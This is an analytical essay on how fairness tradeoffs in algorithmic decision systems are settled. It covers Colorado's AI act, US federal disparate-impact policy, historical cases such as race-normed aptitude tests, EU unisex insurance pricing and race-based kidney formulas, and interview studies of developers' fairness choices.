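Developers must describe to deployers the system's intended uses, the kinds of data it was trained on and its known limitations. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system. If it materially influences a decision against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. That person may then correct false information and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

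These rights help people whom the system got wrong for reasons particular to them, but they are of little use to someone who objects to where the developer set the threshold. The act doesn't require anyone to correct a score or a prediction. In an example from Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the draft that the attorney general's office published in August, a store's software refuses a shopper a credit card. A reviewer checks that the software worked and that the shopper's credit score was below the cutoff, then confirms the refusal. The reviewer doesn't have to ask whether the cutoff is in the right place or whom it tends to exclude. The draft also requires a deployer that relied on a risk score, such as 82 out of 100, to disclose it to the person concerned. The deployer may add statistics about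 everyone else's results but doesn't have to.

Discrimination by software remains illegal in Colorado under the state's older laws. Under the new act, a court that finds unlawful discrimination must divide the fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed. The act also voids contract terms that would shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other. Suppose a vendor ships a hiring tool with a default cutoff, an employer leaves the default in place, and a court awards rejected applicants $100,000. If the court finds the vendor 70% at fault, the vendor owes $70,000, even if the employer had agreed to cover all such claims. A vendor is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for, so it has a reason to choose its defaults carefully or to write narrow instructions.

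Colorado has thus replaced a duty to prevent discrimination with a share of the liability after an applicant proves that discrimination occurred. The applicant must prove it without the test results that the 2024 act might have produced. Colorado kept a separate law against unfair discrimination through insurers' algorithms, and the new act treats insurers subject to that law as complying in their insurance business.

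The attorney general's office issued a revised draft of the rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Much of the argument was about when software "materially influences" a decision, because the act's main duties depend on that test. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says the revised draft presumes influence whenever the person deciding has looked at the software's output and reached the same result. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a good reviewer and a good tool will often agree. They often do, but without the presumption, an employer whose recruiters approve nearly everything the software recommends could claim that the recruiters had reached those decisions on their own. The draft does let employers rebut the presumption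 with evidence of independent review.

Consumer groups, by contrast, complained that the rules were too lenient. Kara Williams of EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Neither complaint was about how large a disparity a system may have, which the new act doesn't address.

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Crenshaw, the state has said it will focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". California's rules on automated decisions start the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that these rules generally require businesses to offer people an opt-out or a human appeal, but exempt certain hiring and admissions tools that work as intended "without unlawfully discriminating". Whether the duty applies to those tools therefore depends, again, on a definition of unlawful discrimination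 from outside the rules.

### The federal government takes a side

President Trump's administration has been far more willing to say which kind of fairness it prefers. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the order, employers who fear such liability will balance their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits. This concern has some merit, because an employer with a selection ratio of 75% may well find it cheaper to hire a few more people from one group than to defend its test in court.

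A president can't repeal a statute, so workers may still sue employers over disparate impact. But they have lost the help of the federal agency that polices job discrimination, which told its staff in September 2025 to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone.

Lending rules are easier to change, because the main credit discrimination statute doesn't mention effects and most of the doctrine comes from regulations and court decisions. The agency that supervises national banks stopped examining them for disparate impact in July 2025. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to state in its rules that the statute doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. The same proposal would stop commercial lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. Together, these changes would leave a lender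 free to use one model for everyone, whatever gap between groups resulted, and would remove one of the few lawful ways to close that gap directly.

In July 2025 Trump also issued an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models must not favour. The order covers chatbots and similar systems, so it does not directly affect risk scores or credit models.

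Federal action against state AI laws may matter more. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws, and singled out Colorado's because it might force models to produce false results. The Justice Department (2026) repeated the point about "false results" when it intervened in the xAI case, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg sees as part of the same policy.

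That phrase fits only some fairness adjustments. If a model estimates risk correctly and a state makes the developer change the estimates until two groups look alike, the new estimates are false. But a court or an employer that moves a threshold changes only how it uses the estimates. And where the recorded outcome is distorted, as it was in the health care algorithm, the correction that reduces the disparity also makes the model more accurate.

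American government has taken positions on these questions for more than fifty years, through statutes and rulings. The administration has openly preferred a conception of fairness that applies the same standard to each individual over one that requires a justification for unequal results. The earlier regime was also a public choice, made by Congress and the Supreme Court.

Officials defend equal treatment as a principle, but they seldom say who will bear more errors under it. An official can support a single risk threshold for Broward County without having to defend the gap in wrongful detentions that Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated it would produce. This is roughly what the theory of blame avoidance would predict. Colorado's legislators did write down a preference for diversity, and their act was in federal court before it took effect.

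Some states still enforce rules against disparate impact. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that it failed to test its underwriting model for disparate impact. One of the model's inputs was the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. A lender that operates nationally may therefore have to look for disparities to satisfy one government while another tells it that they don't matter.

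A rule of equal treatment bars separate thresholds for different groups, but it leaves open what an employer predicts, which facts it uses and where it sets the threshold. Of the two equally accurate hiring models in the earlier example, one wrongly rejected 15 more women than the other. Both apply one standard to everyone, so an employer could lawfully use either under this rule, and those women's chances would depend on which model the developer happened to keep.

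## Cases in which governments chose openly

Governments favour some groups over others all the time. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* gives American tax relief for mortgage interest as an example that most people accept. Public bodies have also made such choices, some more openly than others, about groups such as women, older people and ethnic minorities, and in rules that determine whom a test or model will treat worse. The claim that no government will openly favour one subgroup at another's expense is more plausible in these cases than in tax policy.

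### An aptitude test scored by race

State employment offices in the United States used the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test of basic cognitive, motor and numerical skills, to decide which jobseekers to refer to employers. In 1981 the US Employment Service, part of the Labor Department, began encouraging states to rank applicants by score for every kind of job, according to a notice reprinted in the department's *Bulletin 99-20* (1999). Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average, so a single ranking would have left most of them out. The service therefore converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or everyone else). Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* gives an example from one family of skilled jobs, where a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and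 anyone else at the 38th.

About 30 states used the test, on some 600,000 applicants a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*. A federal agency had decided which groups would get more referrals without doing so openly. Employers received an explanation of the method but not the size of any adjustment. Applicants received their percentiles without learning that the comparison group depended on race, a practice that the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* calls "deceptive".

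The Justice Department considered the scoring illegal and threatened to sue. In 1986 the two departments agreed to stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it. The committee's 1989 report anticipated the COMPAS dispute by 27 years. One of its examples concerned 136 carpenters who had taken the test and whose supervisors had rated their work.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
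|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| People who passed but were poor workers | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

The test treated Black carpenters less favourably than white carpenters who did equally good work. But a pass did not mean the same thing for both groups, and by that standard the test was unfair to white carpenters. The committee recognised that the two standards conflict, and Kleinberg and colleagues later proved a similar conflict for risk scores.

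The committee then chose between ranking applicants by raw score and ranking them within groups. It estimated that if offices referred 20% of white applicants, they would refer 3% of minority applicants under the first method and 18% under the second. Ranking within groups would lower the correlation between scores and job performance from 0.23 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect prediction. The committee thought this loss worth accepting and recommended that offices keep adjusting scores but identify the group each applicant was compared with. It also suggested referring everyone who qualified on either ranking and letting employers choose among them, partly because employers would then be responsible for the make-up of their own workforce.

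Gottfredson accused the committee of trying to "usurp a fundamentally political decision" by presenting it as science. The criticism is partly fair, because the committee had written that the uneven errors gave "scientific grounds" for adjusting minority scores. Its figures could show that able Black workers failed the test more often, but not that preventing this was worth the referrals that some higher-scoring white applicants would lose.

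Congress settled the matter in 1991, while the Labor Department was still considering 1,523 responses to its proposal to suspend the test for about two years. The sponsors of a new civil rights bill were trying to show that it did not impose racial quotas, and they accepted a ban on the adjustments. The ban, which also covers sex, colour, religion and national origin, is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011). The Senate passed the bill 93 to 5 (Miller, *Senate Approves Bill Easing Job-Discrimination Lawsuits*, 1991). The vote is weak evidence of how senators felt about the ban, since it was one clause in a large bill, but Gottfredson writes that the ban met virtually no opposition from either party.

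The committee estimated that if an office dropped the adjustment but kept ranking people, referrals of minority applicants would fall from 18% to 3%. The ban sets a rule for scoring without mentioning this loss, so Congress chose the rule openly but did not have to approve its results. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1991) had defended the same principle, that civil rights law should "obliterate consideration of factors such as race".

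Narayanan describes fairness research as a "back door for values", because technical language can take arguments about redistribution out of public view. He cites a 2017 warning by Solon Barocas that some fairness work might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed. In an early example, the aptitude test's scoring formula lasted about ten years while few people understood it, but politicians quickly abandoned it once they had to defend it.

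### Insurance prices for men and women

In 2004 the EU's governments adopted a directive that banned insurers from setting individual prices by sex, but it let each country keep such prices where sex was a decisive factor in the risk. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), every member state still allowed them for at least one type of insurance, so governments had endorsed equal prices without imposing the full effects on their voters.

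Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, and two individuals challenged the exemption. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the European Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The directive assumed that men and women were in comparable situations when they bought insurance, so the court held that an exemption with no end date worked against the directive's purpose. HFW's *End to gender discrimination* notes that the court ruled this way despite opposition from several governments, the Council and the Commission.

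Women had usually paid less for car and life insurance because they had fewer accidents and lived longer. Men had paid less for annuities, which provide an income for life. Insurance Europe, the industry's trade body, published a forecast that women's premiums for term life insurance could rise by 30% or more and that men's income from annuities could fall by 5% or more.

The European Commission was unusually frank about who would lose from gender-neutral insurance pricing. Its *EU rules on gender-neutral pricing in insurance* (2012) describes two 18-year-olds with the same type of car. John pays €1,200 a year and Mary pays €900. Under the new rules they would pay the same, so Mary's premium should rise and John's should fall. The Commission could be frank partly because it was explaining a decision judges had made.

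The first price changes in Britain matched the forecast. MoneySavingExpert (2012) reported that the average best quote for women aged 17 or 18 had risen by 32% to £2,523, while young men's had fallen by 10% to £3,460. Gil-Bazo (2016), in *Did Europe increase insurance premiums?*, cites a study of 7 million quotes in which, a year later, women aged 17 to 20 paid £9 more than before, but women overall paid £59 less. Car insurance was getting cheaper in general, which hid some of the ruling's effect.

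The ruling did not make men and women pay the same on average. *Men pay 27% more for car insurance despite EU gender rules* reports that the average man's policy cost almost 20% more than the average woman's in January 2013, and 27% more in mid-2017. Insurers may still use real risk factors that correlate with sex. The Commission's guidelines give the example of engine size, since men tend to drive more powerful cars. Some of the remaining gap may therefore reflect real differences in cars and driving. But Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2016), in *How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?*, analysed one car insurer's data and found that dropping sex from the formula probably lets other facts stand in for it among younger and older drivers. The judges barred insurers from using sex, but the people who built the pricing models still chose what to use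 instead.

*ECJ ruling against sex discrimination in insurances key victory for women's rights* (2011), by the campaign groups EWL and AGE, celebrates the ruling on principle, even though many women would pay more. Five years later Michael Gove, Britain's justice secretary, complained while campaigning to leave the EU that the court had increased the price of insurance for women. Gil-Bazo replied that the court doesn't set prices and that insurers could have lowered men's prices instead. Gove's complaint is a good example of blame avoidance, because judges had made the decision and a minister could therefore side with the people who lost from it.

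### A negative weight for women in Austria

Representatives of the government, employers and workers jointly run Austria's public employment service, the AMS. In 2018 the AMS published part of a model for predicting whether a jobseeker would find work. The model added up weights for a person's characteristics and converted the total into a probability. Being over 50 had a weight of −0.70 and being a woman −0.14. Women with caring duties got a further −0.15, while men with the same duties got no reduction.

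If a man has a 68% chance of finding work under this formula, an otherwise identical woman has a 65% chance. The effect of that difference depends on how the AMS uses the result. It planned to give little help to people with more than a 66% chance of finding at least three months' work within seven months, because most of them would manage alone. People with less than a 25% chance in a separate, longer forecast would get cheaper forms of support. Those in between would get most of the expensive training.

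The woman in this example therefore falls into the middle group and gets more help than the man. If being a woman also lowers a person's score in the longer forecast, another woman near the 25% line could lose her training as a result. The published weight doesn't show whether women as a group would gain or lose, because that depends on how many of them are close to each line.

Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, defended the weight as a description of the labour market women faced. The AMS also had a target of spending a larger share of its budget on women than their share of the unemployed. Kopf's defence was reasonable for the prediction, but not for the way the AMS planned to use it. Even if past employment records show that women find work less often, it doesn't follow that an agency should spend less on the people with the worst prospects.

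Researchers and campaigners attacked the model, and in August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned it from the start of 2021. By the time of the ban, the AMS had tested the model but had not fully introduced it. The authority's main objection was that the AMS lacked a sufficient legal basis for this kind of profiling, rather than the weight for women. A court overturned the ban in December 2020, and a higher court set aside that ruling in December 2023.

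### Limits on gaps in housing advertisements

The US government's 2022 lawsuit against Meta over housing advertisements led to a settlement that set numerical limits. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which compares the people an advertiser wants to reach with the people who see the advertisement and adjusts delivery to narrow the gap.

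In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep the gap between the audience an advertiser wanted to reach and the audience that saw the advertisement to 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of housing advertisements, and by estimated race or ethnicity for 81.0%. For example, if women make up half of the intended audience, an advertisement is within the limit if they account for 57% of the views, but not if they account for 65%.

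The EU's lawmakers and standards committee have so far avoided setting a figure of this kind. The Justice Department accepted one for both the permitted gap and the share of advertisements that could exceed it. This was easier because only one company had to comply, and that company had agreed. It was also hard to see who lost out, because when Meta shows a housing advertisement to more women, it has to show it to fewer men, and the men who might have wanted the home never know what they missed.

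Basileal Imana and colleagues (2025) criticised the result in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. The settlement counts views, not people, so Meta could improve its figures by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few women. It also allows Meta to narrow a gap by reducing everyone's access. In experiments with real advertisements, the system did reduce gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers then tested another method that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, which suggests that Meta could have avoided this loss. The government set the limits, but Meta's engineers chose how to meet them, and their choice affected how many people saw the advertisements.

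### Kidney function and lost waiting time

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. From 1999, widely used American formulas raised this estimate for Black patients, by 15.9% in the 2009 version. In the United States, adults can start collecting waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20 or when they start dialysis. If a white patient's estimate was 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood result had an estimate of almost 21, so only the white patient could start collecting time before dialysis.

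In 2021 a task force from two professional bodies, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, recommended a new formula without race. The change did not simply correct a mistake. Inker and colleagues (2021), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared both formulas with direct measurements of kidney function:

| | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the old formula | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
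| Typical error of the new formula | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

An estimate that is too high can delay diagnosis and treatment. The new formula removed that risk for the typical Black patient but increased it for others. Its estimates for Black patients tend to be too low, so they may receive a diagnosis or a lower drug dose too early. An error of about four units matters little for many patients but a good deal for someone close to a cutoff.

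In 2022, the organisation that runs the American transplant system under a federal contract banned race-based formulas for transplant candidates. From January 2023, it required hospitals to find Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed and credit them for the lost time. By March 2024, more than 14,300 people had received an average credit of two years, the Associated Press reported.

The credits did not increase the supply of kidneys. Suppose a Black patient has waited three years and a white patient has waited four. A two-year credit moves the Black patient ahead, and if waiting time decides between them, the white patient has to wait for another kidney. The organisation made this choice publicly and limited the credit to one race. It could justify that limit because each recipient had lost waiting time under a specific rule, and a hospital could calculate how much.

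### A lower value for older people's lives

When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses a rule on air pollution, it puts a money value on the deaths the rule would prevent. In 2002 and 2003 it published alternative estimates for the Bush administration's plans, valuing the life of a person over 70 at $2.3 million and a younger person's at $3.7 million. The 37% discount came from a British survey in which older people were willing to pay less to reduce their risk of dying.

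If a rule prevents 1,000 deaths, 700 of them among people over 70, its benefits are worth $3.7 billion when every life has the higher value. With the discount, they are worth about $2.7 billion. If the rule cost $3 billion, its benefits would exceed its cost only without the discount. Rejecting it would leave older people breathing dirtier air and save money for polluting companies and their customers.

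Campaigners called the lower value placed on older people's lives the "senior death discount" and ran an advertisement offering older people at 37% off. In May 2003 Christine Todd Whitman, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, announced that the agency would stop using the discount. The agency had never fully adopted it, and had published it only beside its main estimate, which used one value for all ages.

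This strongly supports the view that officials get into trouble when they openly value one group less. It is weaker evidence about conflicts between subgroups, because much of the tradeoff was between lives and money, which people find taboo. Returning to one value for everybody was also a choice, but hardly anyone protested that it put a higher value on each year an older person had left. If an 80-year-old has 8 years left to live and a 40-year-old has 40, valuing their lives equally means valuing each of the older person's remaining years five times as much.

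### Which version of the claim survives

Some governments have chosen openly. There may be a pattern in who chooses, how they justify the choice and what form it takes.

| Decision | Made by | Main justification | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on adjusting test scores | Congress | Equal treatment | Ban |
| Equal insurance prices | Court | Equal treatment | Ban |
| Austrian jobseeker model | Jointly run agency | Accurate prediction | Published weight |
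| Meta's advertising limits | Justice Department, in a settlement | Preventing discrimination | Numerical limit |
| Kidney waiting time | Transplant organisation | Correcting past harm | Ban, then credit |
| Lower value for older lives | Federal agency | Survey evidence | Published weight |

Most of these decisions came from courts, agencies or professional bodies, whose members don't face voters. But Congress made one, and Gil-Bazo mentions another by a legislature, a British law that raised women's pension age to match men's. The women affected could work out exactly how much longer they would have to wait. These cases are not a random sample, because courts and agencies publish reasons for individual decisions more often than legislatures do, which makes their choices easier to find.

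Equal treatment is a common justification but not the only one that works. The transplant organisation openly treated Black candidates differently and defended this as repayment for a particular harm. The two decisions based on statistics did worst. Kopf and the Environmental Protection Agency each published a number that appeared to count against a group, and neither number came into regular use. Kopf could say that the weight for women was accurate, and the agency could point to a survey, but neither could answer people who asked why a public body should act on those figures.

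Officials find bans easier because they can prohibit a practice and leave others to find out who loses. Meta's limits and the kidney credits show that governments and the bodies they rely on sometimes go beyond bans. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) describes systems that allocate scarce public services by giving weights to groups, which can be defined by ethnicity, race or gender. One of its examples reserves a fixed share of places in homeless shelters for Indigenous people. An official may find such a share easier to defend than a strict ranking, which leaves the lowest groups with nothing once the money runs out.

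Governments do openly favour one subgroup over another, especially when they can present the choice as equal treatment or as repair for an identifiable wrong. But elected politicians seldom state in advance how many more errors a particular group will bear and call that number acceptable. The evidence for this pattern is only a handful of cases, and some officials have come close to making such a statement, including those in Amsterdam who tried to correct a welfare model's bias before using it.

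## How developers decide in practice

An AI system can go into use even when no official has said how many more errors a subgroup may bear, and its errors will still fall on some people more than others. To learn how this happens, researchers have interviewed developers, and one worked alongside them for six months. They found that developers made some fairness decisions carefully, but in many cases a shortage of data, a customer's wishes or a deadline had settled the matter before anyone discussed it.

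### Turning a business goal into a prediction

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) studied how a team settles on what its model will predict. One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company in 2017, conducted more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of notes.

One of the company's subsidiaries, referred to as CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold them to dealers as "leads". Managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some staff thought quality depended on a person's salary, while others thought it depended on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would finance, so the model would match each person with the dealer most likely to lend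 to them.

But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the team turned to credit scores. It had scores for only about 10% of leads, given as ranges such as 476 to 525, and the ranges varied by supplier. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chance of a loan. A single cutoff at 500 also made the ranges easier to combine, so the team defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500.

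Someone with a score of 480 might have done better under the matching plan, which could have sent them to a dealer who had lent to similar people before. Under the cutoff, dealers might never have heard of them. But matching would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, while the cutoff might have introduced dealers to people they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which plan is fairer. The staff never explicitly debated the ethics of either plan. They dropped the project when the models did little better than chance on people close to the cutoff, so the project probably affected no borrowers, but Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several of the company's other projects.

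### Variables that officials leave out

People who build models for governments seem to make more of these choices on purpose. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 of them in late 2016, including project managers and contractors. The interviewees worked on tax, policing, prisons and child protection in five wealthy countries other than the United States.

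The developers exercised control mainly by choosing inputs. The lead modeller at one tax agency kept an informal list of variables to leave out. It included age and location, although the law allowed both, because the agency didn't usually want to investigate people because of where they lived. A modeller in a justice ministry left out race and called this an ethical decision, even after a foreign academic asked why anyone would omit something so predictive. The ministry's data recorded convictions, not offences, so if courts convict members of some races more readily, a model that used race would reproduce that disparity.

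Other teams passed the choice to someone else. A contractor scoring gang members' risk of knife crime built the model with and without the sensitive variables, showed the police how much accuracy those variables added, and let the police choose. Analysts in a regional police force asked an ethics committee how to use a ranked list of cases involving vulnerable victims. The committee told them to work down from the top, and the force let officers overrule the list.

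In another police force, nobody made the choice. After a tip-off, officers investigated car washes for human trafficking. They had very few other reports of trafficking, so a model trained on their records predicted it only at car washes. The modeller knew what had gone wrong but found it hard to explain to senior officers.

### Complaints, customers and missing data

Commercial teams have had less practice. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies and then surveyed 267 practitioners. They sought out teams whose products had received bad press for unfairness, so their interviewees were probably keener than most to fix the problem. Even so, most of those teams had no fairness metric. In the survey, 21% said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority,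 and 36% said their team gave it none.

Teams often learned about a problem from an angry customer or a newspaper. One software engineer said you find out "if someone raises hell online". This favours groups who complain loudly, and a complaint does not guarantee a fix. Customers told one team that its image-captioning software recognised famous people from some countries but not others. A developer on the team could easily have found more pictures of Beyoncé, but didn't know what the missing Taiwanese celebrities looked like.

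Some fixes avoided a tradeoff between groups by making the product slightly less useful for everyone. For example, when captioning software kept labelling female doctors as nurses, the team replaced both words with "healthcare professional". Several teams patched individual outputs because they feared that retraining the model would have unexpected side effects, but the patches sometimes hurt other groups of users.

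Many teams couldn't choose between fairness metrics because they didn't know which users belonged to which group. American school districts, for example, typically forbid companies from collecting pupils' race or sex. One team working on hiring software built a tool to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided it was too unreliable to use. Without this data, a team can't measure the gap between two groups in its model's results, so any gap will probably remain.

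For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), Madaio, Egede and colleagues studied 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They first interviewed a program or product manager from each team. They then watched seven of the teams in workshops where each team had to choose a measure of performance, decide which groups to test and plan how to get the data.

One team was building software to detect fraud on money-transfer platforms. Its fraud specialists wanted the strictest possible model, while the business side did not want to treat almost every client as a suspect. A team member said the argument nearly became "a literal fight" before the team "gave in to the commercial point of view". The team's manager said the customer defines the best metric, by which he meant the companies running the platforms. The people whose transfers the software might wrongly block took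 no part in the decision. This dispute was about the model's general performance, but when the workshop turned to fairness, the team said it couldn't choose a metric without consulting those companies again.

Every team listed more groups than it could test, and the teams argued most about which to prioritize. Some wanted to start with the worst harms, but few had any way of asking the people affected, so they would have had to guess which harms were worst. One participant suggested multiplying the severity of each harm by the share of users who would suffer it. A harm rated 10 that affects 0.1% of users would score 1, while a harm rated 2 that affects 10% would score 20 and come first. This method tends to put small minorities last, even though it looks neutral.

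Teams also considered what would be easy to fix, what might embarrass the company and which markets mattered most. One team had dealt with British English because that was quick, although its speakers are not a particularly neglected group. The same team released features in order of commercial importance, starting with English in North America. A product manager pointed out that if the software made people more productive, speakers of a lower-priority language would fall further behind by getting it two years later.

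### What newer studies add

More recent interviews suggest that much of this remains true. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports that 11 of 26 practitioners used ordinary performance metrics as a stand-in for fairness, while three used explicit fairness metrics. Six considered fairness negotiable and four called it a core value. Practitioners often prioritized effectiveness, deadlines or new features over fairness. Participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) blamed a lack of time and money for the absence of systematic bias testing. They were aware that reducing bias against underrepresented groups could affect results for the majority. These samples are too small and too different from the earlier ones to establish a trend.

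According to *I think this is fair* (2025), AI experts often choose metrics that are easy to implement and common in legal or compliance work, such as *demographic parity*, which requires equal selection rates. The study's participants mostly preferred other metrics. American employers have a reason to follow the experts, because the four-fifths guideline and New York City's audits both compare selection rates. When developers pick the metric an auditor will ask for, the law determines what they measure, even if it sets no limit on the result.

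More people now influence fairness decisions, or at least researchers have started to notice more of the people who do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research published up to August 2025, lists product managers, lawyers, policy staff, executives, compliance officers and procurement teams among those who shape AI systems. Which of them is responsible for fairness is not always clear. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they would adapt a general fairness checklist to their own products. The checklist tells teams to consider tradeoffs between benefits and harms for different groups. Adapting it involved a lot of negotiation, which colleagues and employers undervalued, and tensions over who owned the process.

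### How much of this is deciding?

These studies suggest that developers only partly decide fairness tradeoffs. The table separates the choices developers made on purpose from those that something else settled.

| What settled the matter | Example | Whose judgement it was |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberate ethical choice | Justice ministry leaves race out of its model | The developer's |
| Options put to a client | Police choose whether to use sensitive variables | The deployer's |
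| Law or legal advice | School software makers may not collect pupils' race | Lawmakers' or school officials' |
| Customer demand | Money-transfer companies define the best metric | The customer's |
| Convenience | CarCorp's cutoff at a credit score of 500 | The developer's, but not about fairness |
| Missing demographic data | Hiring team can't compare groups | Nobody's |
| An accident of the data | Trafficking model predicts only car washes | Nobody's |

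The claim holds for most cases in the table if "decide" only means that the outcome depends on what developers do, but only for the justice ministry and similar cases if it means weighing one group's interests against another's. According to the six-step argument, leaving a default in place is also a choice, which seems right as a statement about responsibility. A company that could have paid for better data and didn't is partly to blame for what it failed to notice.

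Bambauer and Zarsky propose that regulators accept almost any conscientious and well-considered decision. CarCorp's staff were conscientious about data quality, but they had no fairness decision to put before a regulator. A duty to give reasons would therefore make private judgements public and force some companies to make a judgement about fairness for the first time. However, a company could also invent its reasons afterwards.

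### Companies that divide the work

Some companies have described procedures meant to prevent this drift. In *Fairness on the Ground* (2021), Chloé Bakalar and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, explain how their team separates questions about values from questions about facts. Deciding how a product should balance different people's interests belongs to product and policy design. The team can measure whether the product achieves that balance for each group, in its models and in the work of the people who label its data.

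The advantage is that a data scientist who finds a gap doesn't have to decide alone whether it is acceptable. Madaio and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate the two kinds of question neatly, because a company's priorities affect every stage of the work, including how people label data. At CarCorp, for example, the cutoff at 500 came up as a way of reconciling overlapping ranges, and nobody would have thought to send it to a policy team.

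*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, separates equal treatment by the AI from the broader goal of equitable products. LinkedIn gives its AI teams clear guidelines for equal treatment and pursues equitable products through a separate product strategy. The company says this avoids imposing a tradeoff between the two.

That may be true of an engineer's daily work, but the company can still face the tradeoff. Suppose an AI team confirms that a ranking of job candidates treats men and women equally, but few women appear near the top. If a product team wants to move more women up, some men have to move down. Someone senior to both teams has to decide which goal takes priority. Both papers are the companies' own accounts of how their procedures should work, so they are weaker evidence of what happens under a deadline than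 interviews with staff would be.

### An insurer's decision tree

The insurance company AXA has published a more detailed method. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) presents the *Fairness Compass*, a decision tree whose questions lead to one fairness metric. It grew out of a flowchart in *Getting Fairness Right* (Ruf, Boutharouite and Detyniecki, 2020), in which users also stated whether they wanted only to comply with the law or to meet a higher standard.

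Suppose an insurer wants software to flag suspicious claims for investigation. It receives 1,000 claims from customers under 30 and 1,000 from older customers. Its records show fraud in 100 of the younger customers' claims and 50 of the older customers'. The table shows how a reasonable insurer might answer the questions in this case.

| Question | The insurer's answer | Is it a value judgement? |
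|---|---|---|
| Does a policy require better results for a disadvantaged group? | No | Yes, by lawmakers or managers |
| Do the groups' fraud rates differ, and should fairness reflect that? | They differ, and it should | Partly: the rates are facts, but how to treat them is not |
| Does the insurer know which claims were really fraudulent? | Well enough | Partly: someone decides how much doubt to accept |
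| Could investigators' prejudices have distorted the records? | Yes, but a second check corrected most errors | Partly: someone decides when the correction is good enough |
| Does fairness depend more on flags being right, or on finding the same share of real fraud in each group? | On flags being right | Yes |
| Should the software give a score or a yes-or-no answer? | Yes or no | Mostly practical |
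| Which errors matter most? | Suspecting honest customers | Yes |

These answers lead to *predictive parity*, meaning a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. Northpointe used the same standard to defend COMPAS. Suppose the software catches 60% of the fraud in each group and half of its flags are correct. It then wrongly flags 60 of the 900 honest claims from younger customers, or 6.7%, and 30 of the 950 honest claims from older ones, or 3.2%. Honest younger customers are about twice as likely to face an investigation, though the insurer said it cared most about not suspecting honest people.

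The question about whether flags are correct leads to this result. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest as a general rule that when a flag leads to punishment, fairness often depends on how reliable the flags are, and when a flag brings help, it often depends on finding the same share of the people who need it in each group. An insurer that follows this rule takes the branch for predictive value. Equal false positive rates, the measure ProPublica used, are on the other branch. When flags lead to punishment, as in the COMPAS dispute, the rule therefore tends to favour the position of ProPublica's opponents.

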